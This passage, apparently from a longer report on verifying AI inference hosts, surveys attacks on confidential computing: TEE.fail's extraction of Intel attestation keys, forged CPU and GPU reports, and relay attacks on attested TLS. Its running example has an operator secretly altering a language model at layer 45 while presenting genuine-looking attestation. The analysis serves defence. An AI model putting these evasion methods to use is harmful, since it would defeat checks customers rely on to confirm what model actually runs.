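All of this protection depends on keeping the keys that sign the reports secret. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues announced TEE.fail, an attack that obtained such keys from Intel servers using equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for comparable equipment were about $170,000. The servers used current DDR5 memory, and Intel's attestation service rated them as fully up to date.

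Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report for any computer, including one with no TEE. Chuang and colleagues combined forged Intel CPU reports with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different machine. They then ran GPU workloads, including the front end of a language model service, without protection and still passed the attestation for NVIDIA's confidential mode. The forged CPU report was enough, without a key extracted from the GPU, because the virtual machine is supposed to confirm that the GPU report belongs to the same computer.

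Researchers have extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a hostile hypervisor, but the feature doesn't protect against someone with access to the memory hardware.

In the running example, the third host's operator would need physical access to only one genuine server, which could be his own. With the key that TEE.fail extracts from it, he could run an ordinary GPU server, where nothing would stop him from adding v at layer 45, and send the customer reports that describe the approved software.

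Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used devices attached to the memory. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), they targeted SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail research extended WireTap to DDR5, so moving to newer servers no longer avoids this kind of attack.

### Out of scope

Intel replied that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

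This position is reasonable for a data centre with guards, cameras and staff who have no motive to attack a particular customer. A hospital that rents from a large cloud company might accept it, since the hardware still protects against hacked hypervisors and rogue administrators who work remotely. But many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator at all. In a network of strangers' GPUs, like the one VeriLLM is designed for, an operator with a motive to cheat may keep the server at home and have physical access to it.

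The underlying weakness is that Intel's current chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel has said that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, can't change this. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Some blockchain networks are adopting two mitigations. The first is to verify that a server is in a secure data centre. The second is stricter and accepts reports only from specific processors known to be in such places, so a key taken from a server elsewhere won't produce an accepted report. Both require the customer to trust whoever checks the location and guards the building, so neither helps if that is the company the customer suspects of tampering.

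### Reports from the wrong machine

An attacker can also misuse a genuine report. When a customer connects to a protected server, the report must come from a sound TEE, and the encrypted connection must end inside that same TEE. Attested TLS is meant to establish both by adding the report to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that several versions of attested TLS are vulnerable to relay attacks, in which the customer accepts an attestation report from one machine while communicating with another. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers designs that send the report while the connection is being set up. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers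 tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

In the running example, an honest, protected server would supply the report while the customer's prompt went to another server that adds v. The hidden states on the honest server would be correct, but they would not be the ones used to answer the customer's prompt.

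To carry out the attack, the attacker must first obtain the temporary private key used to set up the connection, according to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which reproduces the vulnerability notice for a system called Cocos AI. This is difficult because a sound TEE should keep that key secret, so the attacker needs some other leak to get it. The protocol is flawed because that one leaked key lets the attacker divert a connection that the customer believes is attested.

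The notice has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The IETF draft compares this with lower scores for several attacks on TEE hardware and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less useful for TEE.fail and WireTap, which have no score but are no less serious for that reason to a customer whose operator owns the server.

Developers reacted quickly. In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation was declared vulnerable and archived, and a proposed standard was withdrawn, according to an August version of the IETF draft. Edgeless Systems published its own security notice the same month.

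Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw affects one way of linking attestation reports to connections and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He recommends attest-then-provision, in which a machine must pass attestation before it receives its secrets. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way, so his endorsement isn't independent. In any design, the customer's software must verify that the machine receiving the prompt is the one that passed attestation. If the model is split across hosts, each host must verify the next one in the same way.
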